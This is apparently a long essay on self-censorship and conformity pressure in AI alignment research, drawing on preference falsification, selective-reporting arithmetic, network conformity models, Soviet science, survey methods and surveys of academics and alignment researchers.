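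For example, suppose ten researchers all privately doubt the same belief, and each will say so once enough others have. One will speak alone, two will speak once two others have, and the remaining seven need three, four, and so on up to nine. The first one speaks and nobody follows, so a visitor would count one dissenter in ten. Now suppose one of the two who need two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one. She speaks, which is enough for the other member of the pair, then for the person who needs three, and so on until all ten have spoken, though nobody's opinion of the belief has changed. Kuran used this mechanism to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part.

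This supports Aaronson's advice to wait for the right moment to speak, but nobody can tell from outside whether that moment has come, and if everyone waits until speaking is clearly safe, no one will speak first.

Kuran also argued that preference falsification affects what people know. Most people get most of their opinions from others. If doubters hide their reasons along with their conclusions, newcomers never hear those reasons and may eventually come to sincerely hold a belief that their teachers only pretended to hold. Removing the penalty for doubt then wouldn't bring back the lost arguments. Silence could plausibly damage a field's skill this way, but a few years of caution probably wouldn't be enough if the old arguments were still online.

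### Thirty-two to one

How badly selective reporting misleads people depends on what they know about the reporter's habits. Davis's *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019) illustrates this with a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, though we don't know which side. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports three heads. If she decided in advance which three flips to report, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. But if she reports every head and no tails, the same report means the other seven flips were tails, so the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

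The same logic works for evidence in general. A likelihood ratio tells you how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. To update, you multiply your starting odds by the likelihood ratio of each independent piece of evidence. Suppose ten items favour hypothesis A and ten favour hypothesis B, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. A listener who starts at even odds and hears all twenty ends up where she started:

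2¹⁰ / 2¹⁰ = 1

Now suppose people pass on all ten items for A but only five of the ten for B, and the listener doesn't correct for this:

2¹⁰ / 2⁵ = 2⁵ = 32

She ends at 32 to 1 in favour of A, or about 97% confident, although the full evidence is balanced. More evidence would increase her error. With twenty items on each side and the same filter, she would end at 1,024 to 1.

If she knew that people leave out half the evidence for B, she could infer from the five items she heard that there were about ten, and return to even odds. But if she wrongly believes that they leave out three-quarters of it, she will infer that there were twenty items and end at 1,024 to 1 in favour of B. Someone who overestimates how much the experts are hiding can therefore end up further from the truth than someone who takes them at their word.

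The figure of 32 to 1 assumes that the items are independent. Real arguments often repeat each other, so losing five of them may matter much less. But the general problem is familiar in science. *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands*, a review of selective publication in economics, concludes that it biases estimates and distorts what readers believe. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Sørensen and co-authors, 2018) shows that even when readers anticipate the selection, it can make evidence either more or less accurate, depending on how the data are distributed.

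If only one person reports selectively, you can catch her by comparing her reports with other people's. Davis is more worried about a community in which everyone faces the same penalty, so that honest people all lean the same way. In his example, three of nine relevant facts seem to help the Green faction, three seem to help the Blues, and three help neither. In a Green city, anyone who reports more than one blue fact for every three green ones gets into trouble. Davis scores the resulting decision by how evenly people discuss the nine facts. The best possible score is 3.17, and partisans who suppress every blue fact score 2.58. Honest people who each mention one blue fact, but not all the same one, score 3.03.

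By that measure, honest people lose less than a quarter as much under the penalty as they would under complete suppression. Davis told readers to be sceptical of his made-up assumptions, and one commenter doubted that this score captures bias at all, because hiding three facts of one colour is different from finding only six facts. The small loss also depends on hearing from many people. A listener who hears only one honest resident gets three green facts and one blue one. If each has a likelihood ratio of 2, she ends at odds of 4 to 1.

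Davis's remedy is for people to say how they filter what they say. One commenter tried it, explaining that he generally avoids writing online about national politics, and gender in particular, unless the subject is relevant enough to effective altruism or matters to him personally. But he noticed that the list of dangerous topics changes, and announcing that you don't discuss a topic just as it becomes dangerous can get you into trouble. Still, a reader who knows that he avoids a topic won't mistake his silence for a lack of evidence.

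### Researchers who copy their neighbours

Network epistemology is the study of how the structure of social networks influences the way people acquire, pass on and abandon beliefs (Zollman, 2025). *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) uses it to examine what happens when scientists want to fit in. One of its examples is Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna whose student doctors lost about 10% of their patients to childbed fever, while midwives next door lost 3–4%. In 1847 he made the students wash their hands, and the death rate fell sharply. His peers took offence and rejected the practice.

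In the basic version of their model, ten researchers repeatedly choose between two methods. Method A works 50% of the time and method B works 55% of the time, but nobody knows this at the start. Each researcher uses the method she thinks is better and shares her results with her neighbours in the network, and everyone updates correctly on what they see. Weatherall and O'Connor then add a reward for doing what one's neighbours do:

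value of A = k × (neighbours using A − neighbours using B) + believed success rate of A

The value of B works the same way, and k is the strength of the pressure to conform. With k at 0, all ten researchers came to believe in and use the better method in 96% of runs. With k at 0.1, groups chose the better method only 55% of the time. All ten used the same method in 99% of these runs, but they all believed it was the better one in only about 16%. In most of these runs, an outsider would have thought the group agreed when some members privately disagreed.

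These results come from strong pressure (k = 0.1). A researcher who knows the true success rates knows that B is better by 0.05. If she has one more neighbour using A than using B, that shifts the comparison by 2k, or 0.2, toward A, four times the real advantage of B. The group then chooses almost at random. With k at 0.0005, nine neighbours who all use A shift the comparison by only 0.009, and groups still chose correctly 96% of the time. In this model, then, the harm is very small when pressure is mild and becomes great when pressure outweighs the difference between the options.

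Conformity does less damage when one method is much better than the other, and more when there are many options. With five options and k at 0.5, groups found the best one 19% of the time, compared with more than 88% without pressure. Open-ended research may be closer to the case with many options, since researchers rarely choose between just two ideas.

The shape of the network also affects how often researchers choose the better method. In the corrected version of *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023), simulated researchers arranged in a ring, each with two neighbours, chose it in 87% of runs under strong pressure. Adding a central person connected to everyone reduced this to 57%. In the ring, someone on the border between two groups has one neighbour using each method, so the pressures cancel out and she can follow the evidence. Alignment research, with its shared friends and dominant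 donor, looks more like the network with a centre. But Weatherall and O'Connor note that their model leaves out people who influence many others without feeling much pressure themselves, such as Princess Caroline, who had her daughters inoculated against smallpox in 1722 and helped to spread the practice among the English nobility. A major funder or famous essayist might be more like her than like the central person in the model.

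Mohseni and Williams (2019), in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, people state opinions instead of sharing data. Each person cares partly about being right and partly about agreeing with her neighbours, and listeners allow for this. Someone who gives accuracy 70% of the weight will contradict unanimous neighbours only if she is more than about 71% sure. Someone who gives it less than half the weight never will. So when someone dissents, listeners can infer that she has strong evidence and cares about the truth. These communities always reach the truth in the long run. In the short run, ring networks did best and star networks, where everyone else is connected only to one central person, did worst.

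One reason for the difference is that people in Mohseni and Williams's model receive new evidence whatever they say in public, whereas a group in Weatherall and O'Connor's model stops learning about a method once it abandons it. This suggests that a field can recover from silence more easily than from a decision not to study something. Weatherall and O'Connor also found that groups were more likely to reach accurate beliefs the more often members ignored the pressure and tried the method they privately preferred, which suggests a remedy.

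Neither model measures how much conformity there is in alignment research. Weatherall and O'Connor think their general finding about harm is robust, but they present the more specific results as possibilities. They also discuss earlier work by Zollman in which conformity helps, because copying the majority pools independent evidence when people can't share it directly. They admit that Semmelweis's peers may have rejected handwashing because it didn't fit their theories of disease. The rationalists who ignored Davis may similarly have found his conclusions implausible.

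### Whether the damage stays within the topic

These mechanisms can explain how a group goes wrong about a protected belief. The critics also need to show that its members then reason worse about other things. The best-known relevant experiment is *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), in which Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic gave 1,111 American adults a short problem about data. Some of them saw the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

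| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't use it. Many people see the 223 users who got better and conclude that the cream works. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether crime fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so the right answer favoured the cream or the ban in only some versions of the table.

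Participants who had scored well on a separate test of numerical skill did better on the skin cream problem, whatever their politics. On the gun problem, people's answers depended heavily on whether the correct answer suited their side. Highly numerate participants were about 45 percentage points more likely to get it right when the data favoured their side than when they didn't. Among less numerate participants, the gap was about 25 points. Kahan and his colleagues suggested that skilled people use their skill selectively, checking the numbers when the obvious answer is unwelcome and accepting it when they like it.

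Later studies cast doubt on the idea that numeracy makes the bias worse. Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy*, found no clear support for it. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. So these experiments give little reason to think that the cleverest alignment researchers are most at risk. Even the simpler finding, that people do worse when they dislike the answer, can also be explained without bias. Someone with good earlier evidence that gun bans work has a reason to check more carefully when a table suggests they don't.

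The results of the skin cream problem are evidence against the critics. Americans with strong feelings about guns could use their numerical skill when the same numbers were about a rash, so any impairment seems to have been limited to the charged topic. However, each participant saw only one problem, the task took a few minutes, and no friends or employers were watching. The experiment didn't test what happens to people who spend years defending a bad rule. In a better test, people would repeatedly defend an invalid argument about politics, and researchers would check weeks later whether they accept an argument of the same form about an uncontroversial topic.

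### Soviet science

The Soviet case is closer to a long-term test, because one state imposed official beliefs on several sciences at once. Genetics suffered most. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko denied that genes exist, and in August 1948 he told the agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Institutes then dismissed geneticists and stopped teaching genetics. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, had already died in prison in 1943. Lysenko kept much of his power until the mid-1960s.

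The damage affected how biologists could use evidence. A Soviet paper described a repeat of Mendel's experiments on fairly small samples and claimed the results contradicted his laws. According to a commenter on Alexander's essay, Kolmogorov showed that the results confirmed the laws once you allowed for chance, and Lysenko responded by declaring that mathematics and biology were separate domains. As in the parable, Lysenko had to reject a general method to protect one false belief that it would expose. But he rejected it only in biology, and mathematicians went on using probability theory.

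Physics fared better, even though Soviet ideologues attacked relativity and quantum mechanics as idealist, meaning that they seemed to deny a material world independent of observers. Officials planned a conference for 1949 that might have done to physics what the 1948 session did to genetics, but they cancelled it. The usual explanation is that the physicists building the atomic bomb needed those theories. A bomb built on bad physics wouldn't explode, and that would have been harder to explain away than a failed harvest, which officials could blame on the weather or hide by falsifying the figures.

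Mathematics largely supports Aaronson's advice, since it had little to do with official doctrine and Soviet mathematicians did superb work. Yet the field still lost people who would have been good at it, because the top programmes excluded students of Jewish descent for made-up reasons. So a field can select its people badly even when its subject is far from any protected belief.

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, is the closest of these fields to alignment. In the early 1950s the Soviet press called it a pseudoscience, even as Soviet engineers built computers for the military. The historian Slava Gerovitch, in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002), describes how people could treat these machines as calculators but had to be careful about comparing them to brains. The press campaign mostly hurt the part of cybernetics that dealt with minds and left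 the engineering fairly free. In 1955 a leading philosophy journal published a defence of cybernetics, and the state soon began to promote the field.

Soviet linguistics also had an official theory. Nikolai Marr taught that languages belonged to social classes and that all words came from four original syllables. His followers dominated the field until Stalin rejected the theory in 1950. Having an official theory of language made irregular verbs, one of Aaronson's examples of a safe subject, much less safe to study.

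These cases are a rough guide at best. The fields differed in many other ways, including their military value, and a Soviet scientist could go to prison for something that would lose an alignment researcher a few invitations.

### How close the belief is to the subject

The Soviet cases suggest that a protected belief damages a field's skill most when researchers need to reason about it in their daily work and their mistakes take a long time to show. Genetics met both conditions, and mathematics met neither. Physics arguably met the first, but the bomb would have exposed a serious mistake.

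By this standard, Davis's worry about categories is more relevant to alignment than most political disputes. A researcher who wants to know whether a neural network has learned a human concept and will apply it the same way in unfamiliar situations needs some idea of what makes a category good or bad. If she believed that a category could never be wrong, she would find it hard to describe the failure she was looking for. A colleague who protects a company's models from theft could hold the same belief and still do his job well.

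However, a researcher could accept Alexander's view of categories and still do this work correctly. He thinks a category should serve people's aims, and a safety researcher usually aims to predict what the system will do, so she would reject a grouping that gave bad predictions, just as Davis would. Alexander's and Davis's theories only give different answers when someone has another reason to prefer a particular boundary. For example, a company might not want to call its model's false statements "deception" because the word would worry customers. A researcher who was used to letting people's feelings settle such questions might agree too easily. That would be a loss of skill, but someone would still have to show that she had picked up the habit from a protected belief about something else.

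She would also find some mistakes quickly, because if she misunderstands what a part of a neural network represents, her predictions about the model's behaviour may fail the same afternoon. Someone theorising about the concepts of a much more capable future system can't run that test. The critics' claim is therefore much more plausible for the fairly small group who do this theoretical work than for people who test existing models.

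Even the theorists can learn about categories from examples that upset nobody. Davis explained his theory with dolphins and job titles, and LessWrong's readers liked the essay. The damage would spread as it does in Alexander's parable only if people started rejecting the theory even when the example was dolphins.

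## Measuring what researchers keep to themselves

How much of this damage occurs in alignment depends on how much its researchers hold back, but nobody can observe the questions they decide not to ask. Social scientists mostly estimate such silence by asking people directly, by comparing people's own views with their guesses about colleagues' views, or by running list experiments, in which respondents report only how many statements on a list apply to them. All three methods can mislead, and they are especially hard to use in a field of a few hundred people.

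### Direct questions

Suppose 60 of 200 researchers surveyed report that in the past year they dropped a research question for fear of how colleagues would react. The estimate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 24 to 36%, which is the range of true figures that fit the data reasonably well, given chance differences in who was sampled. The estimate is fairly precise, but it assumes that everybody answered honestly.

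Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, define sensitivity bias as the error that arises when people misreport or refuse to answer because a topic is sensitive. In their theory, a respondent gives a biased answer only if she has somebody in mind whose opinion matters to her, thinks that person could find out or guess her answer, thinks she knows which answer that person prefers, and expects bad consequences for giving a different one. A psychologist who gets an anonymous form from another university probably doesn't need to worry about anyone finding out her answers, but a researcher on a safety team of six might, because her age, gender and job title could identify her.

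The bias can also go either way. Some researchers may deny having dropped anything because they are afraid of their colleagues, or because their community admires independent thinkers and they don't want to admit to cowardice. Others may like to think of themselves as suppressed dissenters, and report that pressure made them drop a project they were never going to finish.

An honest answer can still be wrong if the respondent misunderstands her own motives. She may no longer know whether she dropped a study because her friends would have hated it or because she got bored. If Kuran is right that people can come to sincerely hold beliefs their teachers only pretended to hold, the most successful social pressure would go unreported because nobody would be hiding a different belief.

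### Guesses about colleagues

A researcher can ask each person whether they agree with a statement, and then how they think their colleagues would answer, without asking about fear. If 60% agree but most people guess that hardly anyone does, the group shows pluralistic ignorance.

This still relies on honest answers to the first question. And a gap between people's own views and their guesses about others' views doesn't show that anyone has kept quiet. People may judge the field by a few prolific writers with unusual views, while everyone else would happily state their own if asked. The survey sample may also be unrepresentative, in which case respondents could guess the field's views correctly and still appear to misjudge them.

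### List experiments

The list experiment, which Miller introduced in 1984, lets researchers estimate how many people have done something without asking anyone to admit to it directly. They randomly divide respondents into two groups. The control group sees, say, four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed a conference paper this year" and "I work from home on most Fridays". The treatment group sees the same four and a fifth: "In the past year I dropped a research question because of how colleagues might react." Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true of them. Because the groups are random, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people for whom the fifth statement is true.

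Suppose each group has 100 people and the counts have a standard deviation of 1, meaning that they typically fall about one statement from the average. The control group averages 2.1 and the treatment group 2.4, so the estimate is 0.3, or 30%. The 95% interval is

0.3 ± 1.96 × √(1²/100 + 1²/100) ≈ 0.3 ± 0.28

or about 2 to 58%. The same 200 people gave an interval of 24 to 36% when they answered the direct question. The list experiment is much less precise because the harmless statements add variation that has nothing to do with fear, and because only half of the respondents see the statement that matters.

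An interval of 2 to 58% is too wide to show whether self-censorship in alignment is rare or something most of the field does. A larger sample would narrow it, but the field may be too small to provide one. Getting within 10 points either way would take about 1,540 respondents, and AI safety had only about 620 full-time-equivalent technical staff, according to counts from September 2025. Even if all of them took part, the interval would still run from about 14 to 46%. The groups would be far too small to compare junior with senior staff, or theorists with people who test models.

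A direct question can therefore be the better choice even when some people lie. In the example, the list experiment has a typical error of 14.1 percentage points from chance alone, and the direct question has one of 3.2. The list experiment is more accurate only if dishonesty shifts the direct answers by more than

√(14.1² − 3.2²) ≈ 13.7 points

Blair and colleagues compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions on the same topics and found that the bias in direct answers was usually smaller than 10 percentage points, and about zero for some topics. According to the paper's *Errata*, the bias must exceed 5.6 points before a list experiment is preferable with 1,000 respondents, or 3.9 points with 2,000. One of the largest average biases was 14.2 points, for questions on which people under authoritarian governments might exaggerate their support. Most of this evidence comes from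 surveys about politics, crime, sex and drugs. Professionals' fear of how their friends and funders would react could have a different effect, but anyone who recommends a list experiment for alignment researchers is assuming that they hide more than respondents usually do.

The method also depends on two assumptions, which *The association between Marital Locus of Control and break-up intentions* (2023) sets out in using it to study couples. Adding the sensitive statement must not change how people count the others, and people must count the sensitive one truthfully. The second assumption can fail because the method doesn't always hide a person's answer. As *Confidence interval for the sensitive fraction in Item Count Technique model* (2024) points out, anyone who says that all the statements apply to her reveals that the sensitive one does. A nervous respondent can also report zero to clear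 herself of suspicion. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) proposes a way to estimate how often people misreport, instead of assuming that they never do.

*Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) describes three ways to make the estimate more precise. Researchers can give everyone two lists and put the sensitive statement on a different one for each group, so that every respondent sees it once. If people's counts on the two lists are unrelated, this narrows the interval in the example to about 10 to 50%. Researchers can also pick harmless statements that rarely apply to the same person, which keeps the counts close together and makes it unlikely that all the statements are true for any respondent. Or they can add a direct question and use the list only to estimate how many people answered it with a false denial.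 These methods are worth using, but none of them makes a sample of a few hundred people as precise as a sample of a few thousand.

### What psychology professors said

The most detailed recent study of self-censorship among academics used direct questions. In early 2021, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, interviewed 41 scholars about which conclusions were taboo in their field. They drew up ten statements from the answers, most of them about discrimination or the causes of differences between the sexes or races. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 psychology professors at 133 leading American universities to take an anonymous survey. Of these, 470 answered at least one question, a response rate of just over 10%.

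For each statement, professors used one slider from 0 to 100 to rate how confident they were that it was true, and another to rate how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs about it, for example at a conference. Average reluctance ranged from 26, for the claim that demographic diversity often makes workplaces perform worse, to 50, for an evolutionary explanation of sexual coercion. Individual answers varied widely, from no reluctance to the maximum. The average of 40 across the ten statements is a degree of reluctance, not the percentage of professors who censor themselves. The slider also measures how professors expect to feel, so it doesn't show whether any of them withheld their views.

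Professors who thought a statement was more likely to be true were generally more reluctant to discuss it. The exception was the statement that academia discriminates against Black people, which professors were more reluctant to discuss if they doubted it. This pattern matters more than the averages because it can make one side of a disagreement seem smaller at a conference than it is. Clark and her colleagues don't say which of the ten statements are true, and for each one, some professors were certain it was true and others were certain it was false.

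Tenure made no measurable difference to self-censorship. Professors who probably had it scored 40.0 and the others scored 40.6. The researchers suggest that tenure didn't matter because it protects professors from being fired, which few of them feared much, but not from ostracism or name-calling. If that's right, a secure job wouldn't make alignment researchers much more willing to voice their opinions either, at least when the main risk is losing friends.

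Clark and her colleagues also asked professors which punishments they would support against a scholar who offered a genetic or evolutionary explanation for certain differences between the sexes or races. The table compares their average answers with how much they feared similar consequences for sharing their own views, both on scales from 0 to 100.

| Consequence | Fear of suffering it | Support for imposing it |
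|---|---|---|
| Attacks or shaming on social media | 64 | 11 |
| Ostracism by peers | 55 | 15 |
| Pejorative labels | 53 | 10 |
| Career damage, such as not being hired | 45 | 15 |
| Harm to students and colleagues by association | 41 | 5 |
| Discipline, such as losing a leadership role | 32 | 25 |
| Being fired | 18 | 6 |

This looks like pluralistic ignorance, since nearly everyone fears a punishment that hardly anyone wants to impose. Professors also said they felt contempt for colleagues who petition to retract papers on moral grounds. But the two columns measure different things, and the fear could still be reasonable. If one professor in twenty would join a campaign against a colleague, a department of 40 has two who would, which may be enough to do damage. Students and strangers can also attack a professor on social media, whatever her colleagues think. Clark and colleagues say that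 professors may be misjudging their peers or reacting to a small punitive minority, and that their data don't show which.

The low response rate is a serious weakness. If half of the 470 respondents had some trait, the true share among all the professors could be anywhere from 5% (if none of the other 4,133 had it) to 95% (if all of them did), though either extreme is very unlikely. The researchers compared their sample with 300 randomly chosen professors from the same population and found similar ages, political views, academic ranks and proportions of men and women. These similarities are reassuring, but they don't show whether respondents were as willing as other professors to talk about taboos, which matters most here. The most frightened professors may have deleted the email, and so may those who thought the subject was silly.

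### Scientists whose grants became controversial

In another kind of study, researchers ask people what they did after a specific event. In July 2003 the American congressman Patrick Toomey proposed an amendment to cancel five research grants from the National Institutes of Health, four of them for studies of sexual behaviour. It failed by two votes. That autumn a congressional staff member mistakenly sent the agency a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had compiled the list. The agency reviewed and defended every grant on it, and nobody lost any money.

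Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 of the scientists and then sent a survey to all 162 whose grants had come under attack in Congress or appeared on the list. Eighty-two (51%) completed it. About half said they now removed words that might attract attention, such as "gay", "AIDS" or "needle-exchange", from the titles and summaries of their grant applications. One told her, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Most of them thought these changes were cosmetic.

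About a quarter went further than changing words. Seven percent redesigned studies to make the topics less sensitive, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people from sexual minorities. Another 17% dropped studies or chose not to renew them. Four people changed careers, including one who moved abroad and one who left academic research. But 10% said they felt proud to find their name on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Some of them became more determined to finish the work and publicise it, though they too disguised parts of it.

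Kempner's survey is better evidence than Clark's for the second step of the critics' claim, that social penalties change what people study. Kempner asked about actions and counted them as self-censorship only when the scientists blamed the controversy. She excluded the ordinary tailoring of proposals to a funder's taste. Her response rate also leaves much less room for error. The true share who had removed a word would be about 26% if none of the nonrespondents had done so, and at most 75% if all of them had.

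Still, she had no comparison group of similar scientists who were not on the list, and she asked people to explain decisions they had made over the previous two or three years. She says the study can't establish that the controversy caused the changes. Three people refused to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, while eight were noticeably keen to participate, so the sample could be biased in either direction. The answers were also hard to check against the public record, because scientists had taken the sensitive words out of their applications and a keyword search of the grants database would have missed the projects she wanted to count.

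The scientists Kempner studied were responding to politicians and a lobbying group who wanted to stop their work. An alignment researcher who avoids a question usually worries about the reaction of people she likes, who share her aims and may work with her. We can't tell from Kempner's results whether that would make her less afraid, because they are unlikely to wish her harm, or more afraid, because she has more to lose.

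### Newer surveys, and research on cognition

Later surveys of academics are larger but mostly less informative about research. *Silence in the Classroom* (2024), from the free speech campaign group FIRE, covers 6,269 faculty members at 55 American colleges and universities. Few reported threats or discipline, but FIRE described self-censorship as rampant. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Fear and intimidation’ hurt campus free speech* (2024), 77% of the university staff who took its survey thought that free speech on campus had diminished over ten years, but they were judging the general climate and could have based their answers on the news.

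In a faculty survey summarised by the James G. Martin Center, an American higher-education think tank, 35% of respondents had refrained from discussing certain topics with students, but only 15% had refrained from researching or publishing on certain issues. If that difference is typical, a high overall rate of self-censorship is weak evidence of how much research is never done or published.

Reported support for punishment also varies widely with who is asked and what they are asked about. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, which shares several authors with the study of psychology professors, reviews surveys from the United States, Britain and Canada. In these surveys, 9 to 25% of academics and 43% of PhD students supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who reported controversial findings, so junior researchers may have reason to fear their peers more than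 their professors.

Clark's respondents study minds for a living, but their answers don't show that the science of the mind is full of taboos, or that alignment, which needs that science, suffers as a result. None of the ten statements concerns how people perceive, remember, reason or form concepts, which is the part of psychology that an alignment researcher is most likely to borrow from. The main results also aren't broken down by subfield, so we can't tell from them whether someone who runs experiments on memory is any more guarded than a chemist. The statement closest to Davis's dispute is that biological sex is binary for the vast majority of people. Average reluctance to discuss it was 43, close to the average for all ten.

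The study supports a limited version of the critics' claim. Academics in a related field say that they hold back on certain political subjects, and one side holds back more than the other. This caution would impair thinking itself only if it spread to other topics, and Clark and her colleagues didn't test whether it does.

### What alignment researchers think, and think others think

AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists in early 2024. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that the company recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Eligible respondents were alignment researchers with current grant funding, or effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a particular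 cause. Because anyone could see the posts, the survey has no response rate.

For many statements, AE Studio asked people whether they agreed and then whether they thought their community as a whole did. Alignment researchers misjudged each other on several important points:

- Most didn't expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, within five years. They believed that their colleagues did.
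- They generally didn't regard making AI more capable and making it safe as mutually exclusive aims, but they thought that the field did.
- More than 55% thought that alignment should draw on more disciplines, while they expected a lukewarm response from others.
- They were more hopeful than they predicted about making significant progress on alignment in time.

These results are the closest thing to a measurement of pluralistic ignorance in the field. On each point, respondents thought their colleagues were gloomier or narrower in outlook than those colleagues said they were. In early 2024, a newcomer who doubted that powerful AI was five years away could easily have thought she was in a small minority, when most respondents agreed with her. AE Studio reported no question about whether such misperceptions kept people from stating their views.

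The researchers predicted very accurately which technical approaches their colleagues found promising, with testing models and studying their inner workings at the top and theoretical work at the bottom. One possible explanation for their errors on other questions is that people can see which projects their colleagues choose, but learn about expected dates and private hopes mostly from whoever talks about them. That would produce the errors even if nobody was afraid to speak.

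The effective altruists misjudged each other too. On a five-point scale, they rated the promise of work on AI and other existential risks at 3.84 on average, but predicted an average of 4.43. They expected more than 40% to agree that causes concerned with the long-term future should be the movement's main focus, but only about a quarter did. These gaps might seem to show that members privately doubt the movement's priorities and keep quiet out of politeness.

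A researcher from Rethink Priorities, which runs larger surveys of the movement, disputed this in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Rethink's data included more than 500 people who worked for effective altruist organisations and 800 who did direct work on a cause. Both groups gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority, much as AE Studio's respondents had predicted. If Rethink's sample was more representative, AE Studio's respondents understood their community quite well but were not typical of it.

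AE Studio answered that the two surveys used different questions. Its respondents could call every cause very promising, while Rethink had asked how the movement should divide its resources. That may explain part of the difference in results, but it also weakens the case for pluralistic ignorance, because people may have been thinking about funding when they predicted what others would call promising. AE Studio conceded that Rethink's larger samples and more precise questions were a better guide to action.

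No comparable survey is available to check the alignment results. One reader who had abandoned the questionnaire halfway thought that busy senior people would do the same, and that an unfamiliar company was unlikely to get candid answers. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding and about 75% had done alignment work for more than a year. It listed respondents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, among others. These details are better evidence that the respondents weren't amateurs than that they answered candidly. AE Studio also published the anonymised answers, which lets anyone check its analysis but might have made cautious respondents more guarded.

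AE Studio's survey also invited written comments. The summary of these comments says respondents called the community "small, insular, and overly influenced by a few thought leaders". AE Studio used a language model to condense the comments because it had strong opinions of its own. It favours neglected approaches to alignment and works on them itself. People who write comments often have a complaint, so the comments show that this complaint exists but give little evidence of how common it is.

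### The survey on silence in safety teams

In April 2026, James-Hartree (2026), in *[Research Request] “Prestige Tax”*, asked junior staff at AI safety organisations to complete an anonymous four-minute survey on whether they withhold technical disagreements, basic questions or criticism of the organisation, why they do so, and how much it matters. The post contains no results.

The survey covers the right behaviour, but its design would make any result hard to interpret. It recruits through an open post that describes silence as a likely bottleneck, so people who feel silenced have the most reason to respond. Only junior and mid-level staff are eligible, so their answers can't be compared with their managers'. The organisation behind the survey develops ways to improve discussion in research teams, so it has some interest in finding a problem.

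James-Hartree cites a 2003 study by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin for the claim that 85% of employees withheld important information from supervisors. That figure came from interviews with 40 people and counts anyone who had felt unable to raise a concern at least once. A similar figure for safety teams would be unsurprising, and it would combine silences with very different causes. For example, a new researcher might not ask what a term means when talking to the person whose paper introduced it. She is afraid of looking stupid rather than protecting a belief, and a kinder manager might solve the problem in a week.

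A poll of 59 people at a gathering on existential risk in February 2026 covered extinction, AI timelines and priorities, but has no figures on self-censorship. Some people have described their own fear, particularly of criticising AI companies, but their accounts can't show how common such fear is.

None of these surveys measures what share of alignment researchers have dropped a question, softened a conclusion or hidden a disagreement because of what colleagues or funders would think. The surveys don't identify the topics people avoid, compare what the same people say anonymously and under their own names, or reach those who left the field. They also don't test whether people who hold back do worse research.

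Kempner's approach would be a reasonable way to get the first of these numbers. An outside group could ask all 620 or so technical staff what they had changed or abandoned in the past year, and why. At her response rate of 51%, about 316 would reply. If 30% of those reported dropping something out of fear, the true share could be from 15 to 64%, depending on the people who didn't reply. Getting more replies would narrow that range more than improving how the questions are asked.

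## Checking which questions were avoided: slowing AI and criticising AI companies

Surveys can't show which questions the field avoided, but people who were there have written about two large ones: whether to slow AI development, and whether the companies building AI, several of which employed well-known alignment researchers, were making the danger worse. People now discuss both openly, so those who once avoided them have less reason to hide their motives. But they are recalling those motives years later, often while arguing for change.

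### When worrying about AI was disreputable

Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should eventually expect machines to take control. For decades afterwards, few AI researchers treated this as a professional concern. Their field had lost funding more than once after researchers promised too much, and talk of human-level machines reminded people of those promises. As late as 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

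The penalty for raising the subject was usually mild. One researcher who had worked in a large technology company's AI lab recalled in 2022 that bringing it up was a faux pas even over lunch. Colleagues found it distracting, and also rude because it implied that their own work might be harmful. They suspected anyone who brought it up of caring more about imaginary disasters than about people suffering now.

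At DeepMind the pressure was more organised. Someone who joined its communications and policy staff in 2018 described it in the comments on Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of alignment research at the leading AI companies. When asked about AI causing human extinction, researchers were guided to say that such alarmism came from science fiction and that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design, and then to talk about health or the climate. Loosening this rule took months of internal lobbying, and the commenter said the resistance came mostly from middle layers of the organisation that didn't know enough to take the danger seriously. The commenter still wouldn't say much about how DeepMind's staff regarded rival companies, because the old instincts "run too deep even now".

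This is good evidence that reputational pressure changed what researchers said. There is less evidence that it changed what they studied, since DeepMind had a safety team throughout. But Ngo, who worked on that team, recalls that it struggled to recruit because it took human-level AI seriously, so it mainly hired people without conventional machine-learning backgrounds.

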